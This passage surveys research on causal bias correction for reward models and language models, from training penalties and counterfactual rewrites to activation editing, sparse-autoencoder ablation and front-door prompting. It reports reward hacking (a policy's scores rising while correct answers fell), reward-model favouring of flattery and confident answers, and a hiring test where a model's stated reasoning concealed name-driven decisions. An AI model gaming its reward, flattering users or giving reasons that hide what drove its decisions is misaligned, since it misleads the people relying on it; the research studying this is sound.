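The test is weaker evidence about flattery in general, because the user in the researchers' prompt template suggests the correct answer, so agreeing is never wrong. The experiment shows that the penalty suppresses a stock phrase, which is easier to detect than a tendency to endorse users' mistakes.

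A penalty can also remove useful information. In a test on film reviews, every positive training review mentioned a particular concept, such as music or acting. The conditional penalty reduced the resulting bias the most, but average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept fell from 73.9% to 57.6%. The unconditional penalty reduced the bias less and raised accuracy to 88.0%.

Applied to length, the penalty suppresses every association between score and length, including the one through content, so it does not match the graph's definition of bias. If longer answers are better on average, their scores should be higher on average. Li and colleagues make the related criticism that forcing score distributions to match can erase real differences between groups of responses.

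Their own method penalises a reward model if a small classifier can predict from the model's internal representation which of two responses is longer. This reduced the correlation between score and length only from 0.53 to 0.47. A language model trained with PPO and the corrected reward model averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks, against 62.8% for the baseline, and wrote shorter responses. About three-quarters of that gain came from one benchmark of trivia questions, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%.

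### Training pairs that change one attribute

The penalties require someone to name the cue. Crome, a method that Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, developed at Google DeepMind, instead starts from the qualities that should matter:

1. A language model lists those qualities for the task, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites existing answers to make one quality better or worse and leave the rest alone. The better version becomes the preferred response in a new training pair.
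3. The method also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties, because neither answers it.
4. The reward model trains on the original and new pairs together.

For a tie, the loss is −½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)], where d is the difference between the two scores. The loss is smallest at d = 0, so training discourages the model from raising an answer's score just because it is longer or has more headings. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) refines this method by choosing ties according to how much they influence the model's reliance on a cue.

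Srivastava and colleagues assume that true quality depends only on the listed attributes. They prove, for a simplified model, that the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that the counterfactuals are perfect and that changing a genuine attribute never changes a spurious one. Real rewrites violate both assumptions. Making an answer clearer often makes it longer, as the researchers acknowledge, and training on the new pair then rewards length along with clarity. The ties are meant to counteract this, and removing them made the reward model less accurate.

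Crome raised the accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B from 81.2% to 87.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses. Crome also did better than the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of change that should not affect a response's ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant code. Accuracy on RewardBench was 85.2% when the open-weight Gemma-3-27B wrote the counterfactuals instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, so some of the gain depends on which model writes them.

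The researchers used Crome to choose the best of several responses from a fixed language model, not for reinforcement learning. With 32 responses per prompt, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's choice in 44.8% of cases and the standard reward model's in 21.9%, with ties in the rest. This is a milder test than training, because the language model never adapts to the reward model's weaknesses.

Changing only the style of an answer is no easier than changing only its quality, because a paraphrase may lose a fact or add one. One partial remedy is to rewrite a text twice, first changing an attribute such as style and then changing it back, and to compare the two rewrites. Both rewrites then contain artifacts of the rewriting model, which cancel in the comparison if they are the same in each direction.

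### Splitting the representation

CausalRM, the method of Yang and colleagues, requires neither a named cue nor rewritten texts. It splits the reward model's internal representation of a response into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and computes the score from the causal part alone. Training has several aims:

- The causal part should predict raters' preferences while keeping as little other information as possible.
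- The non-causal part should not predict preferences. A second predictor learns to do so from that part, and the training process adjusts the representation to make it fail.
- The two parts together should be enough to reconstruct the original representation, so that neither becomes empty.

Yang and colleagues trained language models with PPO on each of several reward models and measured how often they solved maths problems:

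| Reward model used for training | Problems like the training data | Other problem sets |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 74.0% | 89.6% |

InfoRM also discards information that does not help predict preferences, but without the split. Its scores kept rising during training while the number of correct solutions fell, a clear case of reward hacking. CausalRM's lead over GoalRM, which learns its representation by contrasting preferred and rejected responses, is only 1.5 and 1.1 points.

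In another test, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training responses. At test time, the phrase appeared equally often in both. The standard reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than when it was trained on clean data, and CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower.

However, these training objectives do not separate causes of quality from causes of rater error. If raters consistently favour long answers, length predicts their preferences, so pushing predictive information out of the non-causal part tends to keep length in the causal part. The limit on information may remove a cue that adds little to the prediction, but the method would not distinguish a strong rater bias from a genuine preference.

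*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different criterion, which is how well a decoder can reconstruct the prompt from the response. The theory is that the prompt can be inferred from a relevant response but not from a spurious cue. Using the reconstruction error in training raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. But a proper refusal of a dangerous request can look less relevant than a harmful answer, so the researchers switch the signal off when it conflicts too strongly with the raters' judgments. They also assume that spurious cues are independent of the prompt, which is plausible for a stock phrase but not for flattery that echoes an opinion stated in the prompt.

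### When a correction moves the bias

Removing one cue from a reward model leaves the others, and reinforcement learning may then make more use of them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, showed this with a simple length penalty. They trained a small Llama model on the score

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens)/100

for λ = 0, 4 and 8. As λ rose, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, which means that a test with only those questions would have missed the problem. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their original levels.

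One likely reason is that shorter answers leave less room for hedging, and reward models tend to favour confident answers. Flattery is another possible substitute. In 14,375 responses to people who described a personal conflict in which other readers had judged them at fault, responses that took the person's side were on average 125 characters shorter. A length penalty could therefore favour such responses, although measured flattery did not change significantly in the training experiment.

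A correction for length bias can look successful on a standard test and still leave a bias among responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that subtracts the overall trend of scores with length. On one benchmark, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original. The correlation within prompts matters more because reinforcement learning compares responses to the same prompt.

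The researchers also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias or removes something useful. This holds even if the true quality of every test response is known, because the result depends on which responses the language model produces after training. Checking a correction therefore requires training a language model with the corrected reward model, or at least using the reward model to select responses, and then measuring both the quality of the responses and the other cues. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to establish that a bias had been removed rather than moved.

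### Preferences and errors

All of these methods need some way to tell what raters value from the mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot provide it. They describe a person by a reward function R, which states what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer who can predict the behaviour π perfectly knows only that

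p(R) = π.

For any R there is a planner that satisfies this equation. The following explanations, for example, fit everything that anyone has ever done:

- The person wants nothing and would act this way whatever they wanted.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and never makes a mistake.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do at each moment, and always makes the worst choice.

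Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes p and R. Any pair that reproduces the behaviour can be used to compute it, so the pair's program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Each of the absurd explanations needs only a few more instructions than that, so they are among the simplest available. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account would be longer, because it would have to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate and for wine.

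Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a realistic account from its reverse. If (p, R) fits the person's behavior, so does (−p, −R), in which the person has the opposite goals and acts against them. The program for the second pair is longer only by the instructions for two minus signs. These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short, as in ordinary languages.

The same problem affects preference data. Suppose that raters choose the longer of two responses 73% of the time, a lead of one point in the Bradley–Terry model:

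| Quality added by the extra text | Raters' bias towards length | Share choosing the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 73% |
| 0 | +1 | 73% |
| −1 | +2 | 73% |

More comparisons by the same raters would only make the 73% estimate more precise. A preference for simple explanations would favour the first row, which assumes no bias. A standard reward model also corresponds to the first row, since it treats every consistent tendency of the raters as something they value.

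Choosing another row requires a belief about what people want or how they err, which observation cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. One such assumption is that a particular change adds no value. Raters could compare the same answers with and without "You are right." If they chose the flattering version 62% of the time, its advantage would be 0.5 points, and developers could subtract that from the score of any response containing the phrase. The experiment measures the 0.5 points, but the developers judge that the phrase is worth nothing. Such an experiment is harder to design for length, because extra text usually adds content.

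Trusted judgements on some of the responses, such as checked solutions to maths problems, can also separate quality from bias. They play the same role as a validation sample in correcting noisy labels, and using them assumes that the checks measure what people want. Another option is to restrict the form that errors can take. Researchers have inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, by writing an equation for the bias in advance. If people also make other consistent errors, the method will treat those as preferences too.

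When a reward model is corrected with an independence penalty, the developers make the normative assumption by naming the spurious cue. Crome instead takes the assumption from a language model's list of the qualities that matter, so any mistake in the list enters the training data as if it were a human preference.

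## Correcting a trained language model through its activations or prompts

The corrections for spurious cues change what a model learns from, such as its training examples or the reward model that scores it. Developers can also correct a trained language model without changing its weights, by editing its prompts or its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing an input).

Here the causal graph describes the network's own computation instead of patients or loan applicants. Each activation is a variable, its direct causes are activations in earlier layers, and the weights determine the equations. Anyone with the weights therefore has the complete structural causal model and can carry out do(x) by overwriting an activation during a run. They can also observe counterfactuals by running the network twice on the same CV and changing one activation in the second run.

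Correcting a bias this way is difficult because a large model computes a huge number of activations for each word, and none is labelled "race" or "flattery". Researchers have to find the activations that carry the bias and change them without damaging their other functions.

### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers ablate a component, removing its contribution, to see whether the model's output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes three common versions. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Interchange ablation, usually called activation patching, replaces it with its value on a different input.

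In their example, a sound-classifying network correctly identifies one recording as a vacuum cleaner and another as rain. They reran the rain recording, but replaced the output of one module in the first block of layers with that module's output from the vacuum cleaner run. The network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and its answer changed to vacuum cleaner. The same swap worked in the second and third blocks, so these early modules carry the information that decides the answer.

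An analyst can look for a bias by giving the model two CVs that differ only in the name. Suppose the model recommends an interview for one and not for the other. If patching a component's activation from the first run into the second changes the recommendation, that component can transmit at least part of the name's effect. That part is an indirect effect of the name, mediated by the component.

Patching needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching is a faster approximation:

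ΔM ≈ (gradient of M with respect to the activation) · (new activation − original activation)

Here M is a measure of the output, such as the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, are enough to estimate the effect of every component. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with each activation, so it is safer to confirm large effects by actual patching.

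Both kinds of test can mislead. Setting an activation to zero may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, in which case a change in the output only shows that the network is damaged. If the output does not change, the component may still have mattered, because other components can compensate for its loss.

### Replacing one direction with a neutral value

Language models often represent a concept as a direction in the space of activations. A simple way to find the direction for race is to average the activations for many texts about black people, do the same for white people, and subtract one average from the other. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, use such directions for a correction called affine concept editing. If v is an activation vector and u is the direction, scaled to length 1, then the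 edited vector is

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the component of v along u and b is a neutral value, halfway between the components of the two groups' averages.

For example, let u = (0.6, 0.8), and let the average component be 5 in one group and 1 in the other, so b = 3. The vector v = (4, 2) has a component of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. The edit subtracts 1 × u and gives (3.4, 1.2), whose component is 3. The edit gives every input a component of 3 along u and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. Setting the component to zero would also make the groups equal, but zero may be far from any value the network normally handles. In this example, zero lies outside the range between the two averages.

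LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, edits the activations as little as possible while making their averages identical in all groups. This mathematically guarantees that a linear classifier fitted to the edited activations, such as a logistic regression, predicts group membership no better than one that gives every input the same probability.

A nonlinear classifier may still identify the group. Suppose that along some direction the activation is +1 or −1 equally often for one group and always 0 for the other. Both averages are zero, so the guarantee holds, but checking whether the value is 0 identifies the group every time. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they could do the same. The guarantee also covers only the data used to compute the edit, and it does not cover how the model's decisions will change.

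Karvonen and Marks did not use LEACE, which needs more detailed labels than are usually available for the running text a language model processes. They also divided the difference between the group averages by each activation's standard deviation, because this did less damage to some models. The resulting direction is not exactly parallel to the difference, so the averages can still differ somewhat after the edit, and the correction has to be justified by its measured effect.

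### Hiring decisions with realistic prompts

Earlier studies had found that language models treat equivalent candidates almost equally if the prompt warns against discrimination. Karvonen and Marks tested this with 111 real information technology CVs, changing the names to suggest a black or white man or woman. Each prompt contained one of four warnings, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of fair hiring principles. In this simple setting, the gaps in interview rates between the groups were close to zero.

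The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, even though the warnings were still in the prompt. When the prompt described Meta, the gap between black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 points for Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model. For GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 6 to 9 points when the models answered only "yes" or "no". Asking them to reason first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10%.

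All of these gaps favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were responsible, but deleting them made little difference, and the cause remains unknown. Each gap still measures the direct effect of the name on the decision, because the researchers set the names themselves, leaving no confounding to adjust for.

To correct the bias, they computed one direction for race and one for sex from a separate set of short, invented scenarios, then edited both directions in every layer and at every position in the text. The gaps fell to under 1 point in most settings and below 2.5 points in all of them. This was a demanding test because the scenarios looked quite different from the CVs. Nguyen and Tan had tried a related method on smaller models, but it removed only about half of the bias and transferred poorly between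 prompts.

The edit also worked when the CVs contained no names. Some of these CVs listed membership of an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically black, and others at Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly white. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. The colleges also differ in prestige and region, so this preference could have had another cause. Karvonen and Marks consider the success of the race edit their best evidence that the models were responding to race.

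The cost varied between models. This table shows accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

In settings without bias, the share of candidates the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. In preliminary tests, using zero as the neutral value for the components worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

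The experiments covered two races and two sexes, and the prompts typically lacked detailed job descriptions. Editing also requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers could correct only the open-weight models. Causally fair text generation lets a user choose which causal paths to keep, such as the effect of sex on salary through education. This edit offers no such choice, because it neutralises the chosen direction regardless of how the model would have used it.

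### Keeping the ability to recognise groups

A model sometimes needs information about a group, for example to choose the right pronoun in a translation or to recognise that a name in a search is Vietnamese. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) examined whether it is possible to remove stereotypes about professions from a model and preserve its ability to tell which group a name suggests.

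They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of features:

v ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + a constant.

Each d is a fixed direction and each f is the strength of that feature for the current input. Training keeps most strengths at zero, in the hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept. Ablating a feature means setting its f to zero. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) evaluated autoencoders with a standard benchmark that ablates the features for a spurious cue. A classifier learns to predict profession from the autoencoder's features, using data where profession correlates with gender. The tester then ablates the gender features and measures the classifier's accuracy on balanced data.

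Shan and Mueller gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or professions and asked it to assign a race, sex or level of education to each. The model assigned the expected sex to 87.3% of names and the expected race to 94.9%. For professions, they measured bias as the distance between the distribution of the model's answers and a reference distribution, which gave every group an equal share for race and sex and came from US labour statistics for education.

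They selected features in two main ways. Attribution picks features with a large estimated effect on the model's answer. Correlation picks features whose strength goes up or down with the group in question. In each layer they ablated the top 100 features by one criterion, or those that met both. These are some of the results, as percentage changes from the original model:

| Ablated features | Bias about professions | Recognition of names |
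|---|---|---|
| Sex, by attribution | −6.1% | +0.8% |
| Race, by attribution | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Race, by correlation | little change | −14.5% |
| Race, by both criteria | up to +95% or more | little change |
| Education, by attribution | +75.5% | not applicable |
| Education, by correlation | −30.7% | not applicable |

In the two race rows for attribution and correlation, the attribution features came from labelling names and the correlation features came from labelling professions. The attribution result suggests that the stereotypes and name recognition depend on partly separate features. Many of the ablated features responded to formal or technical language with no explicit reference to any group.

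But the same general procedure can remove a third of a bias or nearly double it. When the researchers ablated the education features chosen by attribution, the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for most professions, including those where it had previously given a range of answers. The procedure gave no way to predict which selection method would suit which bias, so a user would have to test each method on their own task.

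The effect also differed between professions, which the averages do not show. Ablating race features moved the answers for developers, engineers and sheriffs closer to equal shares, but moved those for janitors and carpenters further away. For sex, the answers for most professions did not change. Equal shares are also a debatable target, because a model that accurately described the workforce would count as biased.

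### Features that are not the mechanism

Researchers often look for a concept with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a probe for truth. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B to label factual statements "True" or "False" incorrectly, and split the probe into sparse-autoencoder features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Ablating 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 changed 27%. Ablating the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%.

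The effect was spread over many features. It grew until the researchers had ablated about 96 of the shared features, then declined because the lowest-ranked ones pushed answers the other way. In a test on 800 statements, ablation changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy did not improve. An analyst who counted only changed outputs could mistake a new bias for the removal of an old one.

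Sparse autoencoders can introduce errors. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained autoencoders on a small artificial network whose true features were known. A badly trained autoencoder contained a close match for each of 22 true features, but 17 of the matches were inert, meaning they never became active when the true feature was present, so ablating them did nothing. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of 22 were inert. Some inert features could still steer the output when Bal activated them artificially. In GPT-2 small, a real but old language model, 1 of 7 matched features was inert, but seven is too few to estimate a rate. Brzozowski and Chung also note that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often learn different features, so two analysts who each remove "the gender features" may remove different things.

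*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that patching can produce a false positive, even though it changes the feature and observes the result. The paper examines causal abstraction, a framework that compares a network with a simpler causal model. The network counts as implementing the simpler model if interventions on matching parts of the two always produce matching outputs. To find the matching part of the network, researchers usually train a search algorithm to look for a direction where patching has the predicted effect.

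A small example shows how the search can go wrong. Suppose that a network represents the subject of a sentence with two numbers. The first is −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman". The second determines the verb: the network writes "are" if it is positive and "is" if it is negative. Both subjects are singular, so their representations are

man: (−2, −1)  
woman: (2, −1).

The first number has no influence on the verb. Suppose we patch the diagonal direction u = (1, 1)/√2 from the woman sentence into the man sentence. The components along u are −3/√2 for "man" and 1/√2 for "woman", so the patch adds (4/√2)u = (2, 2), and the result is (0, 1). The second number is now positive, so the network writes "The man are". The patch itself created this apparent link between the subject's gender and the verb, because its size depended on gender, through the first number, and it also changed the second number.

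Sutter and colleagues prove that a patch of this kind exists whenever one direction separates two groups of inputs clearly enough and another direction controls the output. The two directions can be unrelated. The researchers trained a search for the link between gender and verbs in the model Pythia-1B and found a direction with a strong effect on the verb.

Their second case tests a serious proposal from an interpretability benchmark, that language models might have an internal variable for carrying the 1 in sums such as 27 + 64. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sutter and colleagues found a two-dimensional part of the activations where patching changed the tens digit as predicted, changing the answer from 91 to 81. But removing this part entirely only reduced accuracy on two-digit addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left it at about 99.1%. The model evidently had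 little need for the supposed carry variable, although they caution that it might have compensated for the loss.

The same mistake could occur in an audit for bias. A model might distinguish men's CVs from women's along one direction and decide whom to interview along an unrelated one. A search for a direction that links sex to interview decisions could still find one, even if the model treated both sexes identically.

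The hiring correction is less exposed to this error because it gives every CV the same value along the race direction instead of inserting a value from another CV. If the gap then closes and the model otherwise works as before, the gap probably depended on that direction. We still don't know how the model turned a name into a decision, and editing every layer hardly narrows it down. This matters less for removing the gap, since anyone can switch the names again and measure the gap that remains. A user would have to rely much more on the claim that the edited feature is the mechanism when no such test exists, as with a vaguely defined tendency to flatter.

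Researchers have also corrected biases unrelated to social groups by switching off individual components. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that contribute to confident wrong answers. They used fewer than 50 examples to choose the heads, typically six to eight, and switched them off for all inputs. They report that this brought three models' confidence closer to their accuracy on five tests without making them less accurate. The same improvement would occur if these heads merely raised confidence in general, so it is weak evidence that the heads cause the errors.

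### Written reasoning as a front-door mediator

Users of closed models cannot edit activations, but they can change prompts and collect many answers. Several research groups have tried to use these answers for causal correction by treating a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, as the mediator in the front-door criterion. In their graph, the question affects the reasoning, which affects the answer. An unmeasured variable U, representing biases from the training data, affects both the question and the answer.

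Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Prompting*, proposed the basic procedure:

1. Ask the model the same question many times, with enough randomness to produce different chains of thought.
2. Group similar chains and pick the most typical one from each group. The group's share of all chains estimates the probability of that line of reasoning given the question.
3. For each typical chain, find the most similar worked examples in a training set. Each example shows both wrong and correct reasoning.
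4. Give the model these examples and the chain, and ask it several times to improve the reasoning and answer the question.
5. Score each answer by how often it occurs for each chain, weighted by the group's share, and choose the answer with the highest score.

Suppose that nine chains fall into groups of 4, 3, 1 and 1, and the model answers three times for each group. If the answer "12" comes up once for the first group, three times each for the second and third, and never for the fourth, its score is

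(4/9)(1/3) + (3/9)(1) + (1/9)(1) + (1/9)(0) = 16/27, or 59%.

Two later methods for questions that come with documents use a conditional front-door criterion, which allows a measured variable to affect both the question and the reasoning as long as the analyst adjusts for it. In *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025) replace important names and terms in the documents with alternatives and observe how the reasoning and answers change. In *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask for short sketches instead of full reasoning and use a classifier to choose between the standard and conditional front-door criteria.

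Both papers report higher accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested three models on four sets of questions. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, their method gave exactly the right answer to 48.4% of questions on average, compared with 45.3% for self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought and takes the most common answer. Their method was also more robust than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting to irrelevant text added to the documents.

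The gains in the later paper are larger. The following table gives the percentage of correct answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the last column, Li and colleagues left out the causal weights but kept the other steps:

| Test | Self-consistency | Causal Prompting | Adaptive method | Adaptive, no weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 62.0 | 84.2 | 81.5 | 78.6 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 72.8 | 74.0 | 84.5 | 77.8 |
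| HotpotQA (several documents) | 54.7 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 55.9 |
| Symmetric FEVER (fact checking) | 54.6 | 77.1 | 79.5 | 71.4 |

Symmetric FEVER is the most relevant test here because it is meant to expose models that judge a claim by its wording and ignore the evidence. The adaptive method gained 24.9 points over self-consistency, and 16.8 of those points remained without the causal weights. On the maths problems, 16.6 of the 19.5 points gained remained. Most of the improvement on these two tests therefore seems to come from other steps, such as showing the model examples of wrong and correct reasoning. On StrategyQA and HotpotQA, the weights accounted for more than half of the gain.

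Some of the baselines may also be weak. With Llama-3.1-8B, self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought, solved 30.8% of the maths problems, while a single chain solved 38.1%, although sampling several usually helps. Li and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues tested only models that are small or several years old, so the size of the gains is weak evidence of how much current models would gain.

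### Whether the front-door conditions hold

Higher accuracy does not show that these methods estimate a causal effect. As their formulas stand, the two later methods do not apply the front-door correction. That correction works by averaging over other values of the treatment, here other questions. Both papers argue that the question is fixed and drop this average. Without documents, the formula of Li and colleagues becomes

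Σ_r P(r | q) P(a | r, q) = P(a | q),

where q is the question, r the reasoning and a the answer. By the ordinary rules of probability, this is just how often the model gives answer a to question q, including any bias. With documents, the formula also averages over their contents, but it still does nothing about U. In practice the methods do change the model's answers, because they show it new examples, but the formula does not explain why those changes should remove a bias.

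Zhao and colleagues depart further from the formula. They replace the probability of an answer with the share of runs in which the answer changes after they alter the documents, so this term is zero for an answer that never changes. This may be a reasonable way to favour answers based on the documents over answers from memory, but it does not measure how likely an answer is.

Zhang and colleagues keep the average over questions in their formula. Applying the formula literally would combine the reasoning about one question with many unrelated questions, so they vary only the worked examples in the prompt.

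Another problem lies in the graph. When someone types a question into a trained model, the model's biases have no influence on what the person types. Entering a question is already an intervention, so there is no confounding between question and answer for the front-door formula to remove. Even a perfect estimate of the question's effect would reproduce the biased answers. Zhang and colleagues describe U as a hidden concept or implicit reasoning that the model follows instead of its written steps. But the question sets off that implicit reasoning, which makes it a second mediator:

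question → implicit reasoning → answer.

This path bypasses the written reasoning, but the front-door criterion requires the question to affect the answer only through that reasoning.

A model's written reasoning may not mention a bias that affects its decision. In one of the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, Claude 4 Sonnet reasoned before deciding and still favoured black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 CVs, changing the name reversed the decision. The researchers searched the reasoning in these cases for any acknowledgement of race or sex and found none. The model gave neutral-sounding reasons for both decisions.

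This result does not quite prove that the name's effect bypassed the text. The name could have led the model to stress a candidate's strengths in one version and weaknesses in the other, and the model could then have based its decision on what it wrote. In that case the reasoning would be a mediator, but readers would not see the bias in it.

Researchers could separate the two possibilities by writing the same reasoning into both prompts, changing only the name, and comparing the decisions. If the decisions differed, the name would have an effect that does not pass through the written reasoning. Researchers can test for such a path in a language model, whereas in the smoking and tar example they can only argue about it. They have reason to expect one because the model can still draw on the whole prompt, including the name, while it writes its answer.

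The front-door criterion also requires that no unmeasured variable distort the relationship between reasoning and answer. The same weights produce both, so a bias in the weights can affect both. Zhang and colleagues leave this link out of their graph for simplicity, arguing that models often reason correctly at first and go wrong only in the last step. Li and colleagues make the same argument, but they also cite research by Turpin and others in which subtle cues in a prompt biased the reasoning as well as the answer. The models wrote plausible reasoning for wrong answers, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

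An employer could close the direct path by having one run of the model summarise a CV without the name and a second run decide from the summary alone. The decision could then depend on the name only through the summary. But if the first run described equally qualified candidates differently because of their names, the second run would still pass on the bias.

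## From corrected predictions to decisions

The corrections so far mostly aim at an unbiased estimate or prediction. Using it to decide whom to hire, admit or lend to can itself create a disparity.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give the example of a company whose managers used to hire 51% of male applicants and 49% of female ones. A model given only an applicant's sex correctly predicts a 51% chance of being hired for every man and 49% for every woman. If the company now hires everyone whose predicted chance is at least 50%, it hires all the men and none of the women, and the gap in hiring rates grows from 2 percentage points to 100.

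The cutoff is the most accurate yes-or-no rule available, but it is only slightly more accurate than a lottery that hires each applicant with the predicted probability. The cutoff agrees with what the managers would have decided for 51% of applicants. The lottery would agree for 50.02% and keep the gap at 2 points. Using the cutoff instead of the lottery therefore raises accuracy by about one percentage point and widens the gap by 98 points.

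### Disparity added by a cutoff

Let S be a person's score and Ŷ the decision, which is 1 or 0. Plečko and Bareinboim call the difference M = Ŷ − S the margin complement. In the hiring example it is +0.49 for each man and −0.49 for each woman. Since Ŷ = S + M, the average of Ŷ in any group is the average of S plus the average of M, and the same holds for counterfactual averages. Their main theorem uses this to split the gap in decisions along each kind of path:

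gap in Ŷ = [DE(S) + DE(M)] − [IE(S) + IE(M)] − [SE(S) + SE(M)],

where DE, IE and SE are the direct, indirect and spurious effects of the protected attribute. They also prove that if S is the true probability of the outcome given all the recorded variables, each effect on S equals the corresponding effect on the outcome itself. The S terms then measure the disparity that the decisions inherit from the outcome, and the M terms measure what the cutoff adds. As before, this assumes no unmeasured confounding.

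Suppose managers hired women with probability 0.1 + 0.5W and men with probability 0.15 + 0.5W, where W measures qualifications and is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among women and from 0.2 to 1.2 among men. They would hire 35% of women and 50% of men. If they instead hired everyone whose probability was at least 50%, women would need a W of at least 0.8 and men at least 0.7. That would select 20% of women and 50% of men, doubling the gap from 15 percentage points to 30.

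The result is different if W is a yes-or-no variable, such as a PhD that half of the women and 70% of the men hold. The managers' hiring rates are the same as before, but the cutoff now selects exactly the applicants with a PhD. The table shows the effects of being male, in percentage points:

| Effect | Managers' decisions | Cutoff, W continuous | Cutoff, W a PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 | 10 | 0 |
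| Indirect, through W | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 15 | 30 | 20 |

A cutoff can thus remove the disparity along one path and double the disparity along another. Plečko and Bareinboim use a PhD in their version of this example. They conclude that the cutoff always increases both effects, but their formulas apply only to the continuous case.

The split matters for the legal exception of business necessity. A court might let a company use qualifications that differ between groups but object if the company's cutoff enlarges the difference. Plečko and Bareinboim call business necessity weak if a path may carry only its inherited effect into the decisions, and strong if the cutoff may also change that effect.

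They applied the method to court data from Broward County, Florida, where a commercial score predicts whether people will reoffend within two years. Race had a statistically detectable direct effect on the score but not on reoffending. Turning the score into a yes-or-no prediction with a 50% cutoff changed the disparity markedly along every kind of path. Using data from a Boston hospital, they also simulated a rule that gives closer monitoring to the half of intensive-care patients with the highest predicted risk. The direct effect of race made black patients less likely to be selected, and the cutoff increased this effect. Most of the increase came from a small minority of patients.

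### Fair policies that everyone would reject

A decision-maker could try to prevent such disparities by requiring the decisions themselves to satisfy a causal definition of fairness. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) show that this requirement usually leaves everyone involved worse off.

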